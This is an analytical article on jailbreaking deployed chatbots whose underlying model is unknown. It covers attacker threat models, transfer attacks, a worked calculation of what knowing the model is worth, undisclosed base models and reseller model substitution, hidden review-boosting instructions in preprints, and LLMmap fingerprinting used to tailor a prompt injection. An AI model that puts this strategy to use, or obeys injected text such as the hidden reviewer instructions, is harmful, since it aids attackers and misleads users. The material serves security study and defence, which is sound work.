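# Jailbreaking a chatbot without knowing which model it runs

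## What an attacker can and cannot know about a deployed chatbot

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers usually test jailbreaks on a named model and measure how often they succeed. Someone attacking a deployed chatbot may have less information. For example, customers can see what a shop's support chatbot is for, but they may not be able to see which company's model writes the replies. How much this hinders an attacker depends a good deal on what else the attacker can find out and how many attempts the system allows.

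### The model and the layers around it

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It computes the probabilities using its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns broad patterns of language and fact. Much of the next stage, post-training, is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on data for a particular use. In one common form of fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they rated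 highly.

Safety training happens mostly in this later stage. The developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests, but much of what the model learned in pre-training stays in the weights. Refusing is therefore something like a habit, and a jailbreak is wording that does not trigger it. Developers also write their own jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them, which is called adversarial training. This requires specific examples of failure, so two developers with different examples will probably leave different gaps. That is a first reason to expect the model's identity to matter.

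*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 264 harmful requests, first as plain requests and then reworked with eleven published jailbreak techniques. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, but the effect varied widely between models. The three smaller models lost about 21 percentage points of safe answers, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to the reworked requests than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that a model may refuse because it recognises the look of a jailbreak. If that is right, using a technique poorly suited to the model can produce fewer unsafe answers than asking plainly.

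A deployed chatbot is a system built around one or more models. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The company that runs a chatbot, called its operator, may use another company's model, for example to build a customer-service chatbot. In a typical arrangement, an input filter, often a smaller model, first checks the user's message for signs of an attack. If the message gets through, it is added to the operator's instructions, which the user normally does not see and which tell the main model what its job is and what to avoid. The model writes a reply, which an output filter may block. The operator may later review conversations for signs of misuse and close an account. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this layering defence in depth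 and compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes and safety depends on the holes not lining up.

A jailbreak's success rate on a bare model is an uncertain guide to how well it will work on a chatbot built on that model, and Maple and colleagues expect systems with guardrails to resist attacks better. A chatbot can also use several models, and developers keep fine-tuning models after release, so a name an attacker has learned may refer to a somewhat different model a few months later.

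### Task, identity, weights and feedback

Four pieces of knowledge matter to an attacker, who may have some without the others. The first is the task the chatbot is meant to do. From it, the attacker can guess which requests will look ordinary and which ones the operator has probably forbidden.

An attacker who knows the name and version of the model behind a chatbot can choose attacks that have worked on that model before. They can also rent the model from its developer or download it, then test hundreds of variations without the operator seeing the failed attempts. These tests don't include the operator's instructions and filters, so an attack that succeeds in them may still fail against the deployed chatbot.

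An attacker who has a model's weights can search for a jailbreak more systematically, by computing how each small change to a prompt shifts the probability of a compliant answer and using those shifts to find a prompt that works. A closed model's weights stay secret even if the attacker learns its name. But if the model is open-weight, the name is enough to get full access, because the weights are public and the attacker only needs to know which file to download.

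Feedback is whatever the attacker learns from trial messages before the real attack. Even a refusal is feedback, because its wording may show what triggered it.

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) defines three labels that security researchers use for an attacker's access to the target model, the model that answers in the system under attack. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's weights and internal computations. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. With no-box access, the attacker has no contact with the target before using the attack, and so gets no feedback. The paper sorts twenty attack methods by the access to the target they need: seven need white-box access, three need black-box access and ten need none. However, seven of those ten require the weights of another model, the source model, on which the attacker develops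 the attack. They depend on transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than its source. Four of these seven also assume that the attacker knows which public model the target was derived from.

An attacker can know a great deal about what a target is without any contact with it. None of the three labels specifies whether the attacker knows the model's name. A model-unknown attacker knows the system's task but not which model it runs, and may or may not be able to send trial messages.

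| Attacker | Task | Model's identity | Target's weights | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | yes | yes, from a private copy |
| Black-box, as papers usually test it | known | known | no | yes |
| Model-unknown, with trial messages | known | unknown | no | yes |
| Model-unknown, no-box | known | unknown | no | no |

Most of the "black-box" literature falls in the second row. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, an attack in which a language model under the attacker's control writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt until it succeeds or runs out of turns. The targets were Vicuna, Llama-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude, and Gemini. The experimenters had no weights for five of the seven, but they knew the name of every model and could query it through a public interface.

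Definitions of "black-box" also vary in other ways. *TASO* (2025) counts as black-box an attacker who receives, through OpenAI's interface, the probabilities of up to 20 candidate next words or word fragments. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classes an attacker with similar information as gray-box. In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), the attacker cannot see the weights, the operator's instructions or the safety mechanisms, but may use any number of local models to refine a prompt before sending it. The attacker in *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, adapts to refusals and may practise on stand-in models. All of these definitions depend on what the attacker can see inside the target, and none addresses whether the attacker knows which model it is.

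*Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, in its stated assumptions, to an attacker who does not know which model is the target. Its attacker does not know the target's architecture, weights, training data or safety training. But the attacker may send ten messages for each harmful request and read every reply, and the experimenters chose the targets by name. According to an automatic judge, the method succeeded on 78% of 100 harmful requests against GPT-4.1-mini, 66% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 19% against Claude Haiku 5.5.

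The method uses only the harmful request and the target's replies, so someone who did not know which of the three models was answering could have run it unchanged. The results are therefore fair evidence about an attacker who does not know the model, has ten trial messages, and faces no operator's filters, even though the targets in these tests were known. They do not cover an attacker whose first message has to work.

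### Knowledge of the defences

An attacker can know exactly which model a chatbot runs without knowing its filters or the operator's instructions. An operator might also advertise its filter but not disclose the model. A description of what an attacker knows should therefore cover the defences separately from the model.

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge for a defence that sits between the user and the model. The defence inserts punctuation marks at selected points in each incoming message, which tends to break the patterns that jailbreaks rely on while leaving ordinary questions readable. A defence-unaware attacker prepares jailbreaks against the raw model without knowing that there is a defence. A defence-aware attacker knows that something alters the messages but doesn't know the rule. A rule-aware attacker knows the rule and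 can tune an attack against the defence and the model together.

The experiments tested only the first of these attackers. Reš and colleagues ran 22 kinds of attack, plus the unaltered harmful requests, against 33 open-weight models, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance. The defence lowered the mean score from 6.65 to 4.48 and the share of answers scoring 8 or more from 49.8% to 26.9%.

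It is unclear how much of that protection would survive an attacker who knew about it, but there is reason to be pessimistic. The attacks were fixed texts, prepared with no defence in mind. Reš and colleagues don't claim that the defence is robust against anyone who knows the rule, and they cite earlier work in which tailored attacks beat comparable defences, mostly with success rates above 95%. One attack that uses optimisation to find its wording still had a median score of 8 with the defence in place, and an attacker who knew the rule would use that sort of attack.

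The same filtering rule worked in front of 33 different models without retuning, so an attacker could not infer the rule from the model's name, but one who learned the rule could begin preparing on any available model. When an unfamiliar chatbot refuses a message, the attacker often cannot tell whether the model or a filter blocked it, and so cannot tell which to work on next.

### No-box attacks on image classifiers

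The problem of attacking a model that one can neither inspect nor query is older than chatbots. It comes from the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Most of the early work used photographs. An image that fools one classifier often fools another. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of adversarial examples that transfer between models ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

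Two 2017 papers distinguished kinds of attack that had all been called "black-box". *Ensemble Adversarial Training* separated adversaries who only transfer examples from their own model from interactive adversaries, who send queries to the target. *ZOO* named the stricter condition "no-box", in which the attacker has ordinary labeled images but knows nothing about the target network and cannot query it.

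In the same year Google Brain organised a competition at the NIPS conference that rewarded attacks for working against many defences. Kurakin and colleagues, who describe it, ran every entrant's attack on a secret set of 5,000 images, then gave all the altered images to every entrant's defence. They ranked attacks by the number of times they fooled a defence. One strategy they describe for attackers who cannot query the target is to build the image against several source models at once, on the reasoning that an image that fools all of them will probably fool the target too.

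*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) formally defines this setting. The attacker knows a class of models, $\mathcal{F}$, that contains the target. The attacker also has a reference dataset that resembles the target's training data, and can train a representative model from the class, but knows nothing else and cannot query the target. Because the target could be any member of $\mathcal{F}$, the attack has to work against the whole class. The size of the class expresses how much the attacker knows, ranging from exact knowledge when it contains only the target to almost none when it contains every network of some broad family.

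They then treat the search for an attack as a game between a generator $g$, which alters images, and a classifier $f$, which tries to label them correctly all the same:

$$\max_{g}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(g(x,y,z)),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its true label, $z$ random noise and $\ell$ a measure of the classifier's error, and the generator may change the image only within a fixed limit. The generator's objective is to make the error large for the most resistant classifier in the class. Bose and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, at which the generator's attack is the best available against that classifier. The proof requires the class to be convex, which roughly means that a blend of two members is also a member. Neural networks of a fixed design do not strictly meet that condition, so the theorem suggests but does not guarantee the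 same result for them. In tests against undefended models on two standard sets of small images, the method still achieved an average relative improvement of 29.9% over the best earlier attacks.

The game can be solved completely for linear classifiers. The best attack moves the average image of each class towards the boundary between the classes. Linear classifiers are mostly sensitive to those averages, so the attack exploits something they share and doesn't depend on a quirk of any one classifier. A jailbreak for an unknown chatbot would likewise have to exploit a weakness shared by the models the chatbot could plausibly be running.

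In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) considered an attacker who knew the target model's task and had at most 20 example images from the same kind of problem, but had no queries, no ready-made model and no access to the training set. They trained a small substitute model on each small set of images, then altered a photograph until it misled the substitute. When they sent photographs altered this way to a commercial celebrity-recognition service on clarifai.com, its accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40%, about as far as it fell when they built the attack on a large face-recognition model.

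I would be wrong to carry this straight over to chatbots, however, because the attackers are after different things.

Li and colleagues' attack succeeded if the service gave any wrong name. Kurakin and colleagues call this a non-targeted attack, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer. A jailbreak is closer to a targeted attack because the model has to give usable help with one specific request, and a garbled reply is useless to the attacker.

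### What knowing the model is worth

Bose and colleagues have their attacker prepare for the most resistant model in the class. An attacker who cares about the average result would weigh the candidates by how likely each one is. Let $p(m)$ be the probability that the chatbot runs model $m$, and let $s(x,m)$ be the probability that attack $x$ succeeds on that model. The value of knowing the model is then

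$$\sum_m p(m)\,\max_x s(x,m)\;-\;\max_x \sum_m p(m)\,s(x,m)$$

The first term describes an attacker who learns the model's name and picks the best attack for that model, and the second describes one who must choose a single attack for all the candidates. The difference is never negative, because the informed attacker can always ignore the name and use that same attack.

An invented example makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose that two models are equally likely and that the attacker has three attacks.

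| Invented success rates | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Attack b | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Attack c | 40% | 40% | 40% |

An attacker who knows which model the chatbot runs uses attack a on model 1 and attack b on model 2, and succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know does best overall with attack c, which isn't the best attack on either model, and succeeds 40% of the time, 20 percentage points less.

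If the system allows two tries, and they succeed or fail independently on a given model, the informed attacker fails both with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and so succeeds 84% of the time. The uninformed attacker who uses c twice fails both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and so succeeds 64% of the time. Using a and then b also gives 64%, since one of the two always suits the model. Two uninformed tries therefore succeed more often than one informed try, 64% to 60%. But extra tries only partly make up for not knowing the model, because the informed attacker gets them too. With two tries each, the gap is still 20 points. It narrows to about 15 points with three tries and 10 with four.

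With the same numbers, whether the attacker should identify the model first depends on how many tries are allowed. If a message reveals the model for certain but uses up a try, an attacker with two tries has one informed try left, with a 60% chance of success, and would do better to attack twice blind. With three tries, identifying the model first is better, because two informed tries give an 84% chance and three blind ones about 78%. If a harmless question reveals the model and the operator does not count it as an attempt, asking it is always worthwhile.

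In practice, tries are seldom independent. A model that has refused a text once may well refuse it again. If so, repeating c gains less than calculated, and switching from a to b looks better. The attacker can also learn from each result. In the example, a failure of attack a raises the probability of model 2 from 50% to 69%, and an actual reply carries far more information than the fact of failure alone. Repeated tries have been measured for a related attack, prompt injection, in which an instruction planted in material that a model reads is meant to override what its user or operator asked for. Using developers' own reports for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

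Knowing the model's name doesn't help an attacker choose an attack when the same one works best on every candidate, even if its success rate varies between them. In their ten-message experiments, Tan and colleagues compared their method with PAIR and two other automated attacks, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, and theirs had the highest success rate on all eight models tested. An attacker choosing among those four methods would gain nothing from the name, even though the new method's success rate ranged from 19% to 78% on the closed models alone. Without the new method, the attacker could choose TAP for every model, since it did at least as well as the other two on all eight. But all four methods use the target's replies to adjust to the model as they go. A pattern like that of attacks a and b is more plausible for texts that the attacker must finish before any contact, since they can't be adjusted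 in this way.

The formula also assumes that the attacker's probabilities are sound. An attacker who is certain that the chatbot runs model 1 will send attack a, which succeeds only 10% of the time if the chatbot actually runs model 2. An attacker who was unsure would send c and succeed 40% of the time.

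## Deployed systems whose model outsiders do not know

How well an attacker can guess which model a chatbot runs depends on the information available to outsiders. Many operators show the model's name on screen, but others don't. An operator that buys access through a reseller may not know for certain which model its own chatbot runs.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. By March 2026 it had more than one million daily users and around 50,000 business customers, according to Bloomberg figures cited in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). On 19 March it launched Composer 2, a model for programming. In the launch post, Cursor called the model "frontier-level" and gave its price and benchmark scores. It did not mention there that it had started from another company's model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits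 Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

That other model was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer who posts on X as Fynn discovered this within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's requests through a proxy, a program that relays network traffic and lets its owner read it. One request contained the model's internal identifier, which included the string "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that scores a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The Decoder gives a different account, in which Moonshot's employees looked into the model. The secret lasted about a day, since Moonshot's public reply, which Willison (2026) reproduces, had appeared by 20 March.

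Cursor confirmed the finding. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used to make the finished model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it had been "a miss" not to name the base. Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then named Kimi K2.5 as the base and explained that Cursor had trained it further on a large body of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

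Before Kimi K2.5 was named as Composer 2's base model, an attacker would have known what Composer 2 was for but little about the model it was built on. Afterwards, they could download Kimi K2.5 and practise on it in private. Practising on a public base only partly replaces practising on the model fine-tuned from it, though. The attacker still wouldn't have Composer 2's weights, and the two models may not refuse the same things after that much extra training. Knowing the base stayed useful because Cursor also built the successor, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

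Undisclosed models do not always come to light in a day. Fynn noted that Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and called the gap "probably an oversight". Cursor soon closed it. The method also works only where the user can see the request to the model. A shop's chatbot usually sends that request from the shop's own server, where customers cannot see it.

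Researchers have also had trouble finding out which models applications run. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, two security professionals spent ten days searching the settings pages and discussion forums of AI applications for the names of their models. Some applications had renamed the model or left the name out, so the researchers also searched the applications' network traffic for words such as "model" and "llm".

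Some base models stay undisclosed for much longer. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) notes that the company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base for it. Parikh compared Palmyra X5's one-word answers to everyday questions with those of other models and found that they most resembled the answers of Qwen3 235B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Palmyra X5 was also the nearest match for Qwen3. As Parikh says, this similarity doesn't prove that Writer built Palmyra X5 from Qwen3.

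### How many products name their model

Figures on disclosure are patchy and don't all count the same thing. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026) examined the privacy policies of 25 mental health apps. Fourteen policies mentioned sending users' data to outside AI providers. Five of these named the provider, and the other nine used generic terms such as "AI services". Even a named provider doesn't tell an attacker which model an app runs, because a provider usually sells several. The remaining eleven apps can't be counted as disclosing or withholding a provider's name, since they may not use an outside provider.

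In two studies of medical advice, three of the six consumer chatbots tested left users unsure which model they were using. In May 2026, *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling* tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Microsoft Copilot and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. The first three came with version names, but Copilot and Doubao did not disclose the underlying model. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four products. ChatGPT and Gemini showed version labels, but Copilot and the search chatbot Perplexity did not consistently identify the model behind each response.

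*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the fullest survey of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. It documents 30 widely used agents from public information up to the end of 2025. The leading AI laboratories and Chinese companies ran their own models, while most other developers relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among models from different suppliers.

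When a platform lets companies choose among several models, an outsider who works out which platform a company used for its assistant still doesn't know which model the company picked, even if the platform hides nothing from its customers. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for sales and customer records, selects a model automatically but supports only OpenAI's, so an attacker can know the supplier but not the version.

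The index covers large, general-purpose products and excludes agents built for a single field, so it provides little evidence about an ordinary shop's support chatbot. Staufer and colleagues caution that smaller products may disclose more or less than the ones they studied. These figures therefore can't be used as a disclosure rate for chatbots in general, but they do establish that undisclosed models are common, in mass-market products as well as obscure ones.

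### Routing, fallback and silent updates

A product's name for its model can also be incomplete or out of date. Some services use a router, a program that sends each message to one of several models based on the message's content. An operator might use one to send easy questions to a small, cheap model. A service may also have a fallback model, which takes over when the first is unavailable or when a filter marks the topic as sensitive. In a silent update, the operator replaces or retrains the model without changing the product's name.

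Routing can make knowing a model's name useless to an attacker. Suppose a service runs both of the invented models from the earlier example and sends each message to one at random. An attacker who knows both names still can't tell which model will answer next. Their best choice is attack c, which works equally well on both models, and they succeed no more often than someone who knows neither name.

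There is little reason, however, to build a router that chooses models at random. If the choice depends on the content of the message, the attacker can influence it somewhat through how they write the message. Maple and colleagues found the smaller models in their tests more vulnerable to published jailbreak techniques than most of the larger ones, so a jailbreak might be more likely to succeed if the request looks simple enough for the small model.

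When a chatbot switches to a different model for sensitive topics, an attacker has more trouble identifying the target. Harmless questions reach the ordinary model, and the attack itself may be the first message to reach the fallback model. An attacker who had identified only the ordinary model would then have prepared for the wrong one.

How often operators change models silently is harder to establish. The hip fracture study warns only that operators could change the models behind Copilot and Doubao without notice. Parikh offers some evidence that models sold by name are fairly stable. Fourteen of them answered the same questions again after weeks to three months, and their most common answers matched the earlier ones on 89% of questions. By comparison, two halves of a single day's answers matched on 84%, though each half had fewer samples. By this measure the models had not noticeably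 changed, but an update could well change what a model refuses without changing its one-word answers to questions about colours and fruit.

Two services can also run the same model differently. Parikh tested models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes each request to one of several services hosting the model. Fifteen of them offered DeepSeek V4 Flash, which can reason before answering. The model reasoned on at least 99% of requests at eleven services, on 38% at one, and on none at the other three.

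Some models also receive text that the customer never sees. Suppliers bill by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The same one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. The number of extra tokens was the same for every message, which suggests a fixed block of added text. Parikh could not read that text or tell whether OpenRouter or Grok's developer had added it. An attacker who rents the target's model by name may therefore not reproduce the conditions under which the target runs it.

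### Resellers that serve a different model

Sometimes a provider advertises one model and, on purpose or by accident, answers with another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution. The substitute may be a smaller model of the same family, a fine-tuned variant or a model from a different developer.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a part of the market where it seems common for outsiders not to know which model a service runs. OpenAI, Google and other developers restrict access to their models in some countries, and their prices are high for individual researchers. Unofficial resellers offer the same models more cheaply and without the restrictions. The paper calls these services shadow APIs (an API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another). Zhang and colleagues found 17 of them in the code behind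 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

They then audited three of the services, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They tested 24 endpoints, which are addresses each advertised as serving a particular model. The test compared each endpoint's answers with the known answer patterns of many models. Eleven endpoints failed, and another three deviated substantially from the official model. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37% through each of the three resellers.

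Safety behaviour also differed, with harmful-output scores from the resellers' endpoints ranging from about 0.23 points below the official model's score to nearly twice that score. An operator who builds a chatbot on such an endpoint may have a model that refuses much less, or somewhat more, than the one it thinks it is paying for. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers who measure an attack success rate through a reseller may also be testing a different model from the one they name in their paper.

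According to Zhang and colleagues, when a service fails the checks and behaves like a different model, that supports substitution but doesn't prove it or show whether the seller intended to deceive. They also don't extend the result to the 14 services they did not audit.

Parikh found far less model substitution on OpenRouter, which tells customers which company handles each request. In October 2026, answers from 92 of the 96 endpoints Parikh scored matched the advertised model better than any of 93 other models.

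| Advertised model | Closest match | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | the endpoint served Gemma 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | consistent with Kimi K2.5 with its reasoning turned off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | unresolved |

The first case is clear because the model's replies also named it as Gemma 4, and the billed token counts matched Gemma 4's tokenizer. Mistral ran the Mistral endpoint itself, yet the answers most resembled those of a later Mistral release. That would fit an unannounced update, but the closest match changed between runs, and Parikh does not treat it as an identification.

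The two audits don't conflict, because they examined different sellers. Zhang and colleagues excluded marketplaces like OpenRouter that disclose where requests go. Together, the audits suggest that a model's advertised name is fairly reliable in the open part of the market but suspect in the grey part.

A provider can also substitute only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes providers who could answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model and bill for the advertised one, which no single response would reveal. If an attack succeeds with probability $s_1$ on the advertised model and $s_2$ on the substitute, and the substitute handles a fraction $\rho$ of requests chosen at random, then the attack succeeds overall with probability

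$$(1-\rho)\,s_1+\rho\,s_2$$

With the invented numbers, an attacker who trusts the advertised name and uses attack a would expect to succeed 60% of the time. If the provider sends 30% of requests to model 2, where the attack works 10% of the time, the actual success rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. The attacker would have no obvious way to tell the lower rate from bad luck.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) adds that misconfiguration can cause the same thing, so an operator can run a mixture of models unintentionally. Operators can't easily rule this out. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider. Without it, operators are left with statistical tests on the answers, and a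 determined attacker can run many of these as well as they can.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

In all the cases so far, the attacker could at least send the system a message and read the reply. In July 2025 journalists found people trying to influence AI systems they would never interact with directly. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. Ten days later, according to Smithsonian Magazine, the journal Nature reported finding 18 such preprints, all related to computer science, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. The two counts may largely cover the same papers. Nikkei counted only the lead authors' institutions, which would explain much of the gap between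 14 and 44.

The authors had typically put the instructions in white or microscopic type, which a human reader would not notice but a program that extracts the paper's text would pick up. According to *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), the instructions ranged from one-line demands for a positive review to detailed frameworks for evaluating the paper. Smithsonian Magazine quotes one that was addressed to "LLM reviewers" (LLM is short for large language model) and named no particular model.

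Hidden text that tells a model to praise a paper is prompt injection, not jailbreaking. The reviewer using the model wants an assessment of the paper, and the hidden text is meant to override that request. Developers don't train models to refuse to praise a paper, so the text has no safety training to overcome. How often it works is therefore weak evidence of how often a jailbreak would work.

The authors, on the other hand, are in nearly the same position as the model-unknown attacker with no-box access. They know the task, because reviewers for a given conference ask for much the same things, but they don't know which model a reviewer will use, if any. They have to fix the wording when they submit, and the review they get back may not show whether a model wrote it. They can only test the text beforehand on the chatbots they have access to and hope that the reviewer's behaves the same way.

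*Publish to Perish* (2025) tested how consistently hidden text works across different papers, reviewing instructions and models. The researchers used 26 rejected papers and commercial AI tools, which they operated by hand as a reviewer would. According to a later paper, *ChatGPT* (2025), these experiments found that carefully written hidden text could reliably change the tone of a review or disrupt the reviewing process, but they covered only a small set of models. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this literature, also reports that in several review systems, hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses listed.

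Carefully written hidden text is a harder test for an AI reviewer than a single hasty line. *Give a Positive Review Only* compared fixed hidden instructions with ones that a program had improved by trial and error. The program submitted a paper to a stand-in AI reviewer, read the rating, revised the hidden text and repeated, stopping early if the rating reached ten. The improved text raised scores more reliably. An author could do the same at home, but the feedback would come from the stand-in, so the text would help only if it also worked on the model behind the real reviewer.

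The wording of the reviewer's request also matters. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports an informal test in which hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. Knowing the model would not have helped an author foresee that. Someone who attacks through a document also has to guess what the user will ask, and a wrong guess about that may hurt the attack more than a wrong guess about the model.

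Some methods avoid guessing which model is in use by giving it no instructions. In experiments on AI reviewing, researchers reworded papers without changing their scientific content, and the AI review scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. Such rewording is neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection, but it can exploit a preference that many models share, so an outsider doesn't need to know which model will review the paper.

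### How far an attacker can guess

One objection to this threat model is that outsiders usually know more than it assumes. ChatGPT and Gemini, two of the most widely used chatbots, display version labels. Where there is no label, an attacker can assume one of three model families and will often be right, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed relied on those three.

An attacker who can make a good guess at the model gets much of the benefit of knowing it. Suppose that model 1 in the invented example has 90% of the market and the attacker knows this. Attack a then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%. Not knowing the model's name lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, compared with 20 when the two models were equally likely. Attack a is the better choice when the probability of model 1 is above 60%, and the all-round attack c is better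 when it is below 60%.

Concentration also helps the attacker because an attack that worked on all three dominant model families would work against most of the indexed agents, without the attacker having to guess which model each one runs. Whether such attacks exist depends on the models and can't be determined from market shares.

Knowing the model family still leaves several possible models. In early October 2026 OpenRouter still offered GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and several GPT-6 models, and Parikh was able to query all of them. An operator may stay on an old version for months because it is cheap or because the chatbot works well enough. Someone who correctly guesses that a shop's chatbot runs a GPT model must therefore still choose among versions with different safety training, and doesn't yet know the shop's instructions and filters. If the chatbot accepts ordinary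 questions, its answers may narrow the choice further, an option that someone who hides instructions in a paper doesn't have.

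## Identifying the model from its answers

Asking a chatbot which model it runs is the simplest way to find out, but the answer is often wrong. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) asked 42 models such questions and found that only a few correctly named themselves, usually giving the family, such as Llama, without the version. SOLAR, a model from Upstage, gave its name as GPT-3. Such errors usually arise because developers train models on text that other companies' models wrote. An operator can also instruct a model to give a false name.

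Even a wrong answer helps identify a model if the model gives it consistently and others don't. LLMmap, the tool that came out of this work, identifies models by such distinctive answers, a technique security researchers call fingerprinting. Its name refers to Nmap, a network scanner that can work out a remote computer's operating system from how the computer handles unusual data.

### Eight questions and a classifier

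A good question for identifying a model draws different answers from different models, but much the same answer from any one model whatever instructions its operator gives it. Pasquini and colleagues started with a pool of about 50 questions. A search program selected questions from the pool one at a time, always adding the one that raised accuracy the most. Accuracy levelled off after eight questions.

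Some of the eight questions are about the model's maker or its training data. The rest include a plainly harmful request, statements about public controversies and a greeting that mixes three languages. Three also contain text meant to make the model ignore its operator's instructions. The harmful request helps identify the model because models word their refusals differently, and an operator's instructions seldom change that wording.

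A classifier, here a small neural network, then takes all eight answers as input and picks one of the 42 models. To train it, Pasquini and colleagues simulated applications with 60 different sets of operator instructions, such as those for a bank's assistant or a fitness tracker. They also varied how randomly the model chose its words, and in about a fifth of the configurations they added retrieved documents or a template for step-by-step reasoning. They trained the classifier on half of these instructions and settings and tested it on the other half.

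The classifier named the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with the first three. Its worst result, about 85%, was for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it tended to confuse with another company's fine-tuned version of that model.

Pasquini and colleagues also used LLMmap's result in an attack. They ran their own copy of HuggingChat, an open-source chat application with web search, on the open-weight model Phi-3-mini. After LLMmap identified the model, they used a downloaded copy of Phi-3-mini to develop a prompt injection, which worked on the application. The application had received only eight questions before the attack. This was a single demonstration with no untailored attack for comparison, so we can't tell how much knowing the model improved the attack's chance of success.

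Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, trained a program to choose the questions by trial and error. Its best three questions identified nine small open models 93.9% of the time, against 82.2% for three questions picked at random from the same pool. LLMmap's first three questions did nearly as well on a harder test, which included more models and, unlike this one, varied the operator instructions.

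### Models missing from the list

This kind of classifier always picks a name from its list, even when the chatbot runs a model that isn't on it. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a second version, which turns a model's eight answers into a list of numbers called a signature. They trained it to give similar signatures to answers from the same model and dissimilar ones to answers from different models. The attacker can add a new model without retraining by asking it the eight questions and storing its signature.

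| What LLMmap had to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pick from a fixed list of 42 models | 95.3% |
| Match a signature, for a model used in training | 91% |
| Match a signature, for a model added after training | 81% |
| Decide whether a model's signature is missing from the database | 82% |

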